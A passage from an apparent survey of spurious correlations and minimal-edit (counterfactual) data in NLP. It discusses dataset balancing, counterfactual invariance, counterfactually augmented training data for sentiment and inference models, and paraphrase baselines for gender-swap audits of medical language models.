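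Balancing pairs of words as well, then triples and so on, can remove more spurious correlations, but it also removes useful information. If "very good" appears in as many positive texts as negative ones, a model can't learn anything about the label from that phrase alone. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would remove all information about the label. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes every spurious correlation while keeping enough to learn from.

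Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. When a text leaves something out, people rely on defaults, such as the assumption that someone who receives a gift is probably happy. A model trained on data in which gifts make people happy only half the time would lack that default. They still think balancing is useful for removing some correlations, but not for removing all of them.

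### Correlation without dependence, and dependence without correlation

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, makes the more basic objection that correlation is the wrong thing to measure. He calls Gardner and colleagues' condition "uninformative input features" and tests it on a small artificial grammar. Each sentence consists of a food, a verb phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective, in that order. The sentiment depends only on the verb phrase and the adjective.

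In the first version, reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. A number α between −1 and 1 sets the strength of this tendency. Positive pizza sentences and negative sushi sentences each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. If α = 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. The label correlates with the food word but doesn't depend on it, so "The pizza was delicious" stays positive when "pizza" is changed to "sushi".

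The second version shows the reverse. The table gives the number of sentences of each kind for every 100 positive and 100 negative ones. The "ordinary" figures are illustrative and based on the assumption that people use negation sparingly and more often to complain than to praise.

| Sentence | Sentiment | Ordinary use | Balanced use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious. | Positive | 95 | 50 |
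| The pizza wasn't disappointing. | Positive | 5 | 50 |
| The pizza was disappointing. | Negative | 80 | 50 |
| The pizza wasn't delicious. | Negative | 20 | 50 |

If the words are balanced in the data, half of the sentences with "wasn't" and half of those with "delicious" are positive. Neither word alone predicts the sentiment, but changing either one reverses it. A researcher who looked only for correlations would find nothing wrong with a model that ignored "wasn't".

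With ordinary use, only 20% of the sentences with "wasn't" are positive, compared with 83% of those with "delicious". Both words correlate with sentiment because people don't use negation equally often in all four cases, even though nobody has rejected any examples or followed a leading instruction. Avoiding this would require the exact balance in the last column, and a larger grammar would need many more such coincidences. Eisenstein concludes that almost every word in real text will correlate with the label.

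He therefore argues that researchers need domain knowledge to decide which correlations matter. For example, we know that a different group of reviewers could prefer sushi, so a model that relies on "pizza" may fail on their reviews. A group that uses "delicious" as an insult is much harder to imagine. In general, how often people use words together changes more easily than what the words mean.

This doesn't refute Gardner and colleagues' advice about test design. If no single word in a test predicts the label, a model can't pass by relying on one word, whatever the reason for the correlation. But it doesn't follow that a model should ignore every word that predicts the label.

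### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from what an edit should do to the model's output. An analyst first chooses some aspect Z of a text that shouldn't matter, such as the cuisine in a restaurant review. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and all else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

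f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

For example, a model should predict the same sentiment for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". This is a requirement on the model's predictions, so the model can meet it even if cuisine and sentiment correlate in the data.

The definition doesn't specify what Z should be. Suppose a model predicts whether shoppers will find a product review helpful, and its answer changes when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!". Sentiment and helpfulness could be linked because books get kinder reviews and more "helpful" votes than other products. They could also be linked because enthusiastic customers write longer and more detailed reviews, which really are more helpful. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide whether either link is spurious in a given application. They also prove that an invariant model isn't always the best one, because it has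 to ignore the extra detail too, even if that detail is useful everywhere.

Their experiments show why the choice matters. They trained BERT to predict whether Amazon reviews were helpful, and varied the number of votes a review needed to count as helpful by its rating, so that only 30% of highly rated reviews were labeled helpful. BERT did worse than chance on test reviews where the figure was 80%. Models that they had penalized for letting predictions vary with the rating did much better on these reviews, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

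They also treated the presence of negation words in MNLI as something that shouldn't affect predictions. Taken literally, this would be a mistake, since "The man is sleeping" and "The man is not sleeping" can't both follow from the same premise. But nobody can observe how a text would have read with a different Z, so they trained models to meet a weaker statistical condition. For MNLI, the condition is that among pairs with the same correct label, predictions should not vary with the presence of negation.

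A model that always answers correctly meets this condition, because it labels every contradiction a contradiction, with or without "not". But it isn't, and shouldn't be, counterfactually invariant to "not". The penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation and lowered overall accuracy only slightly, which is a reason to stop models from relying too much on negation, but not to make them ignore it.

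### Necessary and sufficient features

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike* separates the two kinds of feature that the word "spurious" tends to run together. It measures a feature in two ways:

- **Probability of necessity.** Take an example that has the feature and the label. How likely is the correct label to change if we replace the feature with something else that fits the context?
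- **Probability of sufficiency.** Take an example that has neither the feature nor the label. How likely is the correct label to become the one in question if we put the feature in?

Both are averages over many contexts. A film title such as "Titanic" scores near zero on each. It may correlate with positive reviews because the film is famous and well liked, but replacing it with another title almost never changes whether a review is positive. Exceptions include "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

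"Not", by contrast, can be necessary for a label without being sufficient for it. If a review calls a film "not good", removing "not" makes the judgment positive, but a review can also use the word in praise, as when it calls the plot "not predictable". In the SNLI example about two dogs running through a field, adding "not" to the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" produces a contradiction, while adding it to the neutral hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" leaves the label neutral.

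Word overlap is also the same kind of feature as "not". If the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor", then "The actor paid the doctor" follows. Replacing "actor" with "teacher" lowers the overlap and makes the hypothesis neutral. Most replacements of a shared word would do the same, unless the new word is a synonym, so overlap is usually necessary for entailment, but HANS shows that it is not sufficient.

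The paper defines the spuriousness of a feature as one minus its probability of sufficiency. By this measure, "Titanic" and "not" are both highly spurious, and only their probability of necessity distinguishes them. The paper says its definition may be too strict, because context can modify the effect of almost any feature.

This measure of spuriousness is too lenient in one respect, because sufficiency only takes into account examples that don't already have the label. In Eisenstein's balanced grammar, the only positive sentence without "wasn't" is "The pizza was delicious", and adding "wasn't" makes it negative. The sufficiency of "wasn't" for negative sentiment is therefore 1 and its spuriousness 0. But a model that called every sentence with "wasn't" negative would be wrong on half of them, because it would mislabel "The pizza wasn't disappointing".

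The next table applies the definitions to "not" in a film review, with "Titanic" for comparison. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the first two definitions as common in research on language.

| A feature is spurious if... | "Not" | "Titanic" |
|---|---|---|
| it correlates with the label for no good reason | Not spurious, since negation affects meaning | Spurious |
| the correlation fails in new data | Depends on how the new reviewers use negation | Spurious if the new reviewers dislike the film |
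| it correlates with the label at all (competency) | Spurious | Spurious |
| changing it shouldn't change the output (counterfactual invariance) | Not spurious, since the right answer often changes | Spurious |
| it isn't sufficient for the label | Spurious, but often necessary | Spurious, and almost never necessary |

### What this means for tests

Researchers can test a feature like "Titanic" with one kind of edit, replacing the title and checking that the output stays the same. A feature like "not" needs more than one kind because a model can be wrong about it in two opposite ways, as four short reviews show.

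| Review | Correct | Model that ignores "not" | Model that uses only "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good. | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| The film was not good. | Negative | Positive (wrong) | Negative |
| The film was bad. | Negative | Negative | Positive (wrong) |
| The film was not bad. | Positive | Negative (wrong) | Negative (wrong) |

Each model gets two of the four right. A contrast set of the first two reviews would expose the model that ignores "not", but the model that uses only "not" would pass. To catch the second model, researchers have to keep "not" and change something else, for example by pairing "not good" with "not bad". So the result of a test for reliance on "not" depends on which edits its designers choose, even if every edit is minimal and every label is correct.

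Changing the rest of the sentence also makes errors harder to interpret, because the model has to understand the new words in combination with the feature. A model might get "not bad" wrong because it relies on "not", or because it has rarely seen the phrase. HANS has the same problem, since some of its constructions are rare in MNLI.

A model can do worse when a necessary feature changes even if it never learned a shortcut based on that feature. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike* trained RoBERTa only on MNLI pairs with high overlap, with all labels equally common. The model couldn't learn from these pairs that overlap predicts entailment, yet it did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially when the correct answer was entailment. In the same experiment with an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, accuracy was about the same with and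 without the marks. Entailments with low overlap often depend on knowledge that the other pairs don't require, such as the fact that northern Canada is cold.

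## Does training on minimally edited examples stop models relying on shortcuts?

Training on minimally edited examples can weaken a particular shortcut, but the benefit often doesn't extend to new kinds of text. The effect depends largely on what the editors change. If they reverse the verdict of a film review but leave in the word "horror", that word stops predicting the label. But if they change a cue and the label together, training on the edits can strengthen the shortcut.

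### The first experiments

Kaushik and colleagues, who introduced counterfactually augmented data (CAD), defined a spurious association as one that comes from confounding, such as a common cause, and not from a direct or indirect causal effect. In their film reviews, "horror" predicts a negative label and "romantic" a positive one. Horror films may also tend to have something else that reviewers dislike, such as poor production, but the word "horror" doesn't make a review negative. Editors told to make a negative review positive without unnecessary changes will therefore leave "horror" in place.

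The researchers sampled 2,500 reviews from the film site IMDb, leaving out the longest fifth, and gave each one to two crowd workers to revise. They kept one revision per review, which left 1,707 originals with their revisions for training and 488 for testing. For SNLI, edits to about 1,670 training pairs produced 6,664 new ones. Workers spent four to five minutes on each revision and earned 65 cents per revision. The study cost $10,778.

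| What the editor did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the rating | "3 stars out of 10" | "8 stars out of 10" |
| Suggested sarcasm | "a deep and realistic view" | "a 'deep' and 'realistic' (who are they kidding?) view" |
| Turned a fact into a hope | "is fantastic" | "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Added a qualifier | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |

Kaushik and colleagues then trained models on original reviews, revised reviews or both, and tested them on each kind. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a recurrent network and for BERT.

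| Training reviews | Recurrent network: original | Recurrent network: revised | BERT: original | BERT: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

(The paper's introduction gives 81.7% instead of 81.5% for the network trained on both original and revised reviews.) The network does badly when trained on either set and tested on the other because "horror" and similar words predict opposite labels in the two sets. Doubling the number of original reviews barely improved its accuracy on revised ones, so the improvement from mixed training must come from the edits and not just from more data. BERT trained only on original reviews lost much less accuracy on revised ones than the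 network did.

The same pool of editors revised the training and test reviews, so a model could also improve by learning the editors' habits. BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the edits do contain detectable patterns. Reviews from other sources are a better test. The recurrent network classified 82.7% of Amazon reviews correctly after training on a mix of original and revised reviews, compared with 65.9% after training on the same number of originals. BERT improved from 80.0% to 85.1%. Both models also improved on Yelp reviews and tweets.

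In natural language inference, the edits helped most when workers had revised the premise. All three models in the next table are copies of BERT.

| Training pairs | Original SNLI | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |

Training with the edits raised accuracy on revised premises by 20 points compared with training on the same amount of ordinary data, but lowered accuracy on SNLI itself by about 4 points. The edits also made the hypothesis less informative on its own. A network given only hypotheses classified 60.2% of SNLI correctly after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but 44.0% after training on the mixture. Like earlier hypothesis-only tests, this result doesn't show how much BERT had relied on the wording.

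### Two editors, two minimal edits

Two workers revised each film review, so Kaushik and colleagues could check whether both changed the same words. They divided the number of positions that both workers changed by the number that at least one changed. The average was 25.5%. At that rate, two workers who each changed ten positions would have about four in common. Agreement was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words or punctuation marks, and 16.2% for the longest reviews.

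Different minimal edits can change a review's sentiment, so no single edit reveals everything the sentiment depends on. One editor may change the adjectives and another may add sarcasm, and both can follow the instructions perfectly. A model trained on one editor's revisions gets evidence about the features that editor happened to change.

### Comparisons at equal size and equal cost

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether training on the SNLI edits helps on a different dataset, MNLI. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or on only the 1,700 original pairs.

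Training on the edited data worked better than training on the 1,700 starting pairs alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. One likely reason is that the edited set was less varied. It contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set, because a minimal edit repeats most of its original.

On most of the diagnostic tests, the two larger training sets also gave similar results. The exception was the negation stress test, where adding edits made the model less robust than training on the starting pairs alone, and the edited data gave the worst results of all three sets. HANS didn't help to compare the training sets, because every model got less than 3% of its examples right.

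Editing could still be worthwhile if it is cheaper than writing. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, investigated this with the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. Their workers wrote variations of existing questions, changing at most four words. If a new question costs 1 and an edited one costs *r*, then the cost *b* of *C* groups, each with one original and *c* − 1 edits, is

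b = C × (1 + (c − 1)r)

Suppose the budget is enough to write 1,500 new questions, and each group has one new question and three edited versions of it. If an edit costs a third as much as a new question, a group costs as much as two new questions, so the budget covers 750 groups, or 3,000 questions. If an edit costs as much as a new question, the budget covers only 375 groups, or 1,500 questions.

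When an edit cost as much as a new question, a RoBERTa model trained on groups of edited questions did about as well as one trained on independent questions on two of the three test sets. When an edit cost 60% as much or less, training on groups was better. At a third of the cost, the gain was about 10% on an expert-written contrast set and 5% on questions from another dataset. Khashabi and colleagues count this as a success for editing, but part of the gain may come from their procedure, which encouraged workers to keep editing until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in the right answer.

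Their cost estimate is also uncertain, because they paid 20 cents per edited question but only assumed that a new one would cost 60. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020) compared five ways of collecting inference data, including one based on editing, and found that annotators took three to four minutes per prompt with all of them. If that is typical, editing isn't cheap enough to be worthwhile.

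### Why partial edits can do harm

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute the mixed results to what editors leave unchanged. In one of their examples, a premise mentions two children eating pizza, and an editor changes the label from entailment to contradiction by changing the hypothesis from "The two children near the lady are eating something" to "The two children near the lady are drinking something". Every word except the verb appears under both labels, so a model that learned from these two sentences alone would use only the verb. It would then label a hypothesis about three children eating as entailment, although "two" was just as relevant as "eating".

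They formalize this with a linear model that predicts a label *y*, either +1 or −1, from a weighted sum of features, with weights that minimize the squared error. Each feature has a normal distribution whose mean has the same sign as *y*, or the opposite sign after that feature is edited.

A small example has three features. A is whether the verb matches the premise, B is whether the number matches, and S is a shortcut, such as the length of the hypothesis. Suppose each feature averages +1 for entailment and −1 for contradiction, and that within each label the features are independent and have a variance of 1.

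- **No edits.** The three features look equally useful, so each gets a weight of 1/4.
- **Editors change only A.** Each edited copy keeps its original values of B and S but has the opposite label. Across originals and copies, neither B nor S is correlated with the label, so both get a weight of 0. A gets 1/2.
- **Editors change A and B.** Only S loses its correlation with the label. A and B get 1/3 each.

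From these weights we can calculate how often each model gets the right label on three kinds of test data.

| Edits in training | S predicts the label as before | S is uninformative | S predicts the opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 88% | 72% |
| A only | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| A and B | 92% | 92% | 92% |

Editing only A removes the shortcut, since accuracy no longer depends on S. But it also stops the model from using B, because training has the same effect on any feature the editors left alone, whether valid or spurious. Partial edits are therefore better than no edits only when S is misleading. When S is merely uninformative, the model does better without them.

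Joshi and He derive a general condition for the case in which S is uninformative at test time. They assume that the valid features have a total strength of 1 and that the shortcut is equally strong. Let *m* be the share of the valid strength that belongs to the edited features. The squared distance from the ideal model's predictions is 1/6 without edits, and with partial edits it is

(1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

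Partial edits therefore do more harm than good if *m* is less than one half. The paper gives a threshold of about 0.77, but its proof omits the covariance between the edited and unedited features, which are correlated because both depend on the label. The correction doesn't affect the main point. In the table above, partial edits do more harm than good even when *m* is one half, because the shortcut there is weaker than the valid features combined, so removing it helps less.

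### Do real edits behave like this?

Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals plus 700 edits of a single type. They compared the result with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table's columns show accuracy on test pairs with three kinds of edit.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
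| Edits that replace words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Edits that replace phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training on replaced or inserted words improved accuracy on the same type of edit and lowered it on the other types, as the linear model predicts. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category, transferred better. But in a BoolQ experiment where edits made up about 7% of the training data, training on replaced words improved accuracy on every type of edit. Most of the loss in accuracy also disappeared when 90% of a larger SNLI training set was ordinary data.

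Varying the type of edit also helps. When Joshi and He included more types of edit but kept the total at 1,400 pairs, accuracy on MNLI rose. But collecting more edits of the same types had diminishing returns. The edited data was better than ordinary SNLI data below about 2,000 examples, and worse above that. Edits also helped a stronger pretrained model less. On MNLI, they raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. These results help explain why Kaushik and colleagues found gains, which were largest for small models trained on little data, while Huang and colleagues found none.

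The SNLI edits also strengthened two known shortcuts. They increased the share of contradictions among pairs with a negation in the hypothesis, where contradiction was already the most common label, and the share of entailments among pairs with more than 90% word overlap. Accuracy on the negation stress test was 49.6% after training on edits, compared with 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, it was 55.7%, compared with 63.3%.

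Editors can easily create a link between negation and contradiction by adding "not" to produce contradictions, because the cue then changes with the label. Whether this happens depends on how researchers set up the editing. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* reports that giving annotators a sentence to start from largely removed this link.

### Noise, and editors who guess the context

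Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give a different explanation of why models use spurious features. Suppose a valid feature x₁ causes the label, and a spurious feature x₂ is correlated with x₁ only through a common cause. A linear model that observes x₁ exactly gives no weight to x₂. If it observes x₁ with noise, x₂ contains some of the information hidden by the noise, so the model gives x₂ some weight.

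For example, if all the effects in their model are 1 and all the other variances are 1, then noise of variance *v* on x₁ gives the weights

w₁ = 3 / (3 + 2v) and w₂ = v / (3 + 2v)

Without noise, the weights on the valid feature and x₂ are 1 and 0. With *v* = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and with *v* = 3 they are equal. The researchers argue that a network's imperfect representation of words has a similar effect, although the words themselves aren't noisy in this sense. Editing the valid feature breaks its link to the common cause, so x₂ no longer helps, even if the noise remains.

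To test this account, they replaced words in the training reviews with random ones. If editors had found the valid features, randomizing the words they changed should lower accuracy on new kinds of text the most, while randomizing the other words should lower it less or even raise it. For a simple word-based classifier, randomizing all the edited words lowered accuracy by about 11 points on IMDb and 28.7 points on Yelp. Randomizing the unedited words lowered it by about 10 points on IMDb and raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp.

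BERT fits the prediction less well. On Yelp it lost 31.4 points when the edited words were replaced with random ones, and 13.6 when the unedited words were replaced instead. The edited words evidently matter more, but the unedited ones are still useful, as we would expect if editors change only some of the valid features.

*Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) describes another way editors can miss relevant cases when they change the shortcut and keep the label. The example is again a model that judges whether product reviews are helpful, and its answer shouldn't depend on whether the reviewer liked the product. Suppose 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic. Sarcastic reviewers write in a positive tone about products they dislike and in a neutral tone about products they like.

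Suppose an editor has to rewrite a positive review as the same person would have written it with the opposite opinion. The reviewer was most likely sincere, so the editor writes a negative version. But if the reviewer was sarcastic, the right counterfactual is a neutral review. Editors who always assume sincerity never write that version, so the model can still treat neutral reviews differently. Mouli and colleagues prove that this can happen in general, but they don't measure how often it happens in real data. They suggest giving editors several possible contexts to write for.

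### Edits written by language models

Editing by hand is slow, so researchers have long tried to automate it. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues tested four older programs that rewrite a positive review as a negative one or the reverse. A simple classifier trained with edits from any of these programs did worse on Amazon reviews than one trained on the same number of original reviews, while human edits improved the classifier. Newer language models produce much better edits than these programs did.

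Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, uses minimally edited examples to target known artifacts. The method first finds two-word phrases in SNLI that predict a label, such as "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times in contradictions and never under another label. GPT-5-mini then edits the premise to change the label, leaving the hypothesis as it was. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both check whether the edit is small and natural and whether the new label is right. The method discards any edit that either model rejects.

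Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained model, on SNLI. He then trained it further on 14,631 originals and their edited versions, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of ordinary SNLI data. For the mixture, he drew a new random sample of ordinary data in each pass.

| Further training | Original SNLI accuracy | Contrast-set accuracy | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
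| Contrast pairs only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Contrast pairs and ordinary data | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

The hypothesis is the same in both members of each contrast set, so a model that uses only the hypothesis has a consistency of exactly 0%. The model must therefore have used the premise to raise its consistency to 81.0%. This doesn't show that it became better at inference in general, because the 468 test sets come from the same editing process as the training data. Román Jaimes reports no results on other datasets and no comparison with further training on equally many ordinary pairs.

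The edits could also introduce a new shortcut. If premises edited by GPT-5-mini have a recognizable style, a model could learn to detect that style and reverse the label that the hypothesis suggests. The judges might not notice such a style because they check examples one at a time. They also follow a special rule that anything the premise doesn't mention is absent from the scene, and the model may have learned this rule from the edits they accepted.

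*CoBA* (2025) changes parts of a text's content and has a language model rebuild the text. It found that data made for one model may not help another. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses edited answers to train reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. A language model improves or worsens an answer in one respect, such as its accuracy. Irrelevant properties may change too, so the training data also includes pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question and labelled as ties. These pairs teach the reward model that such differences shouldn't matter on their own.

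### Removing a shortcut at test time

Edits can also reduce the effect of a shortcut without any training. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit the input to produce one version for each value of a known shortcut and average the model's predictions:

f(x) = Σₛ wₛ M(τ(x, s))

Here τ(x, s) is the input *x* with the shortcut set to *s*, M is the model's predicted probability, and the weights wₛ add up to 1. Suppose a model grades a maths solution and the shortcut is the user's opinion of it. The model might give a 90% probability that the solution is correct if the user agrees with it, 50% if the user is unsure and 20% if the user disagrees. With equal weights, the average is 53% whichever opinion the user expressed.

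The researchers tested six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on maths grading and on deciding whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal. Gender was the shortcut in the second task, and Claude Opus wrote the edits. They trained the models on data in which the shortcut strongly predicted the label, then reversed the association in the test data. The table shows the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 means guessing. The models in the table were trained to predict both the input text and the label.

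| Method | Maths grading | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Model without edits | 0.062 | 0.271 |
| Best calibration method, given the shortcut's value | 0.436 | 0.933 |
| Equally weighted average over edits | 0.700 | 0.913 |
| Weighting chosen by automatic checks | 0.725 | 0.930 |
| Model trained on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 |

The calibration methods adjust the model's probabilities without editing the shortcut. One did as well as the edits on occupation, but all did much worse on maths. Without the special training, the models scored 0.113 on maths and 0.762 on occupation. Equal weighting raised these scores to 0.609 and 0.792. The improvement on occupation is small, perhaps because the models relied less on gender before the researchers trained them to.

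The method requires someone to know the shortcut and list its values, and the editor must change nothing else that matters. The theoretically optimal weighting also needs the probabilities the model assigns to the input text, which many commercial services don't provide. The method changes only the averaged answer, so the model itself still depends on the shortcut as much as before.

### What training results say about edits as tests

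If training on edits improves a model, the edits must contain information the model had failed to learn or use. But the improvement is weak evidence about what the model relied on before, as it is with inoculation by fine-tuning. It could come from breaking the shortcut, from having more examples or from learning the editors' style. To distinguish these causes, researchers need a control model trained on the same number of ordinary examples, and tests the editors didn't write. Kaushik and colleagues had both for film reviews, so their evidence is stronger.

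Minimal edits can still be good tests even when training on them gives disappointing results. A single correctly labelled edit can show that a model answers wrongly when "two" becomes "three". Training a model to handle numbers, verbs and negation requires edits to all three, varied enough that the model doesn't learn to ignore whatever wasn't edited. Huang and colleagues therefore still recommend edited examples for evaluation, but advise against crowdsourcing them for training with current methods.

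Gaps in coverage limit what we can conclude from a passing score. Joshi and He's model trained on inserted words got 79.3% right on test pairs with inserted words and 55.0% on pairs with changed negation. A researcher who tested it only on inserted words would have concluded that it responds well to small changes of meaning. And since two editors of the same review mostly change different words, a contrast set with one edit per item may miss a failure that another editor's version would expose.

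## Does an edit to one feature change only that feature?

An edit to one feature almost always changes something else too. Anyone who uses a minimal edit as a test assumes that the two texts differ only in the feature under study, and so attributes any change in the output to that feature. But changing a feature such as a patient's gender requires changing words, and the new words have their own frequency, length and associations. The model may respond to any of these.

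### One variable, many wordings

Researchers can test whether a model's medical advice depends on the patient's gender by editing only the words that indicate gender. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of clinical triage, asks a language model to make this edit by swapping pronouns, nouns such as "mother" and phrases such as "52-year-old male", while keeping all other medical content "exactly as written".

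Even when the editor follows instructions, someone must choose which words express gender. The main edit in *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, changes both the gender word and the patient's first name, so either could cause a different answer. The audit therefore also tests each change separately. One version turns "Keisha, 59-year-old female" into "Keisha, 59-year-old male", and another replaces "Keisha" with "Aaliyah" and keeps the gender. This helps, but Keisha is an unusual name for a man, and a model might respond to the mismatch.

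Epidemiologists call a treatment with many possible implementations a **compound treatment**. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) gives the example of "prevention of obesity". The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical man called Zeus, who gains 20 kilograms by the age of 40. He dies of a heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but not if he gains it by eating more. So gaining 20 kilograms has no single effect on Zeus.

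It would have one if every way of gaining the weight led to the same outcome. This assumption is called **treatment variation irrelevance**, and it is sometimes reasonable. For example, experts agree that it makes no difference whether someone runs around a park clockwise or counterclockwise for exercise.

Researchers who edit a text to change one feature need to assume that the edit changes only that feature, because they control the words but not the feature itself. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) discusses experiments in which people read descriptions of a political candidate. Many different sentences could tell them that the candidate served in the military, but researchers can only assign people a particular text.

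The effect of one exact edit, such as replacing "male" with "female" in a given prompt, is still well defined. It is harder to attribute a change in the output to gender rather than to those particular words.

### Comparing gender swaps with paraphrases

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of swapping all the gendered words in a question with the effect of paraphrasing part of one sentence. They used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, leaving out those where gender is clinically relevant. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% figure is not good evidence on its own that the model's diagnoses depend on gender.

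A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after gender swaps and 6.0% after paraphrases. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), so the larger model did respond more to the gender edits than to ordinary rewording. But the difference was only 1.4 percentage points, and a researcher without the paraphrase baseline would have reported 7.4%.

To build the baseline, Yang and colleagues calculated what share of a question's tokens (words or pieces of words) the gender swap had changed. They then asked GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changed about the same share. In one question from a later experiment, a patient asks why their arms hurt after sneezing. The gender swap changed one of the 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changed one, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

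An edit needs to be compared with a paraphrase that changes a similar amount of text, because models change more answers when more of the text changes. When researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrasing 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. Researchers who compared a one-word gender swap with a heavy paraphrase could therefore miss a real effect of gender, and those who compared a long stylistic rewrite with a one-word paraphrase might attribute to style an effect of the amount of editing.

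### MedPerturb with a baseline

The same method casts doubt on an earlier finding. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) reported that language models are more sensitive than clinicians to a patient's gender and style of writing. They asked models and medical students three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, and needed a resource such as a lab test.

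Llama-3-8B edited the cases by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the patient sound unsure ("maybe", "sort of"), or adding "colorful" language ("wow", "really"). For the two gender edits, its instructions were to make "no other changes".

To measure how stable the answers were, Gourabathina and colleagues used mutual information:

MI = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of cases with answer *a* before the edit and *b* after it, and p(a) and p(b) are the overall shares of each answer. Mutual information is high when the answer before the edit helps predict the answer after it. The researchers found that mutual information was higher for the clinicians and concluded that the clinicians' decisions were more stable.

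However, mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are. If a model answers "yes" to every case, before and after the edit, its answers are perfectly consistent, but their mutual information is zero because the first answer doesn't help predict the second. The models in this study almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended extra resources. Their low mutual information may therefore partly reflect one-sided answers rather than unstable ones.

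Yang and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models on 100 of the original cases and compared each edit with a matched paraphrase. Four edits, three questions, five measures and two models gave 120 tests. After a correction for the number of tests, only five were significant, all for colorful language on the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any measure.

The colorful edits changed the smaller model's answers about managing at home more often than the paraphrases did, by 17 percentage points. This result is slightly less certain because the edits were so extensive that GPT-5.2 sometimes couldn't write a paraphrase that changed the text as much. But half of the paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target amount of change, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain the effect.

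The conclusion also depends on what researchers compare an edit with. The next table counts the 24 combinations of edit, question and model.

| Comparison | What it controls for | Result on MedPerturb |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt, asked again | Randomness in the model's answers | 14 of 24 combinations show an effect |
| The original with an irrelevant sentence added | Sensitivity to a small addition | Several style edits show an effect, but no gender edits |
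| A matched paraphrase | Sensitivity to the same amount of rewording | 2 of 24 combinations show an effect |

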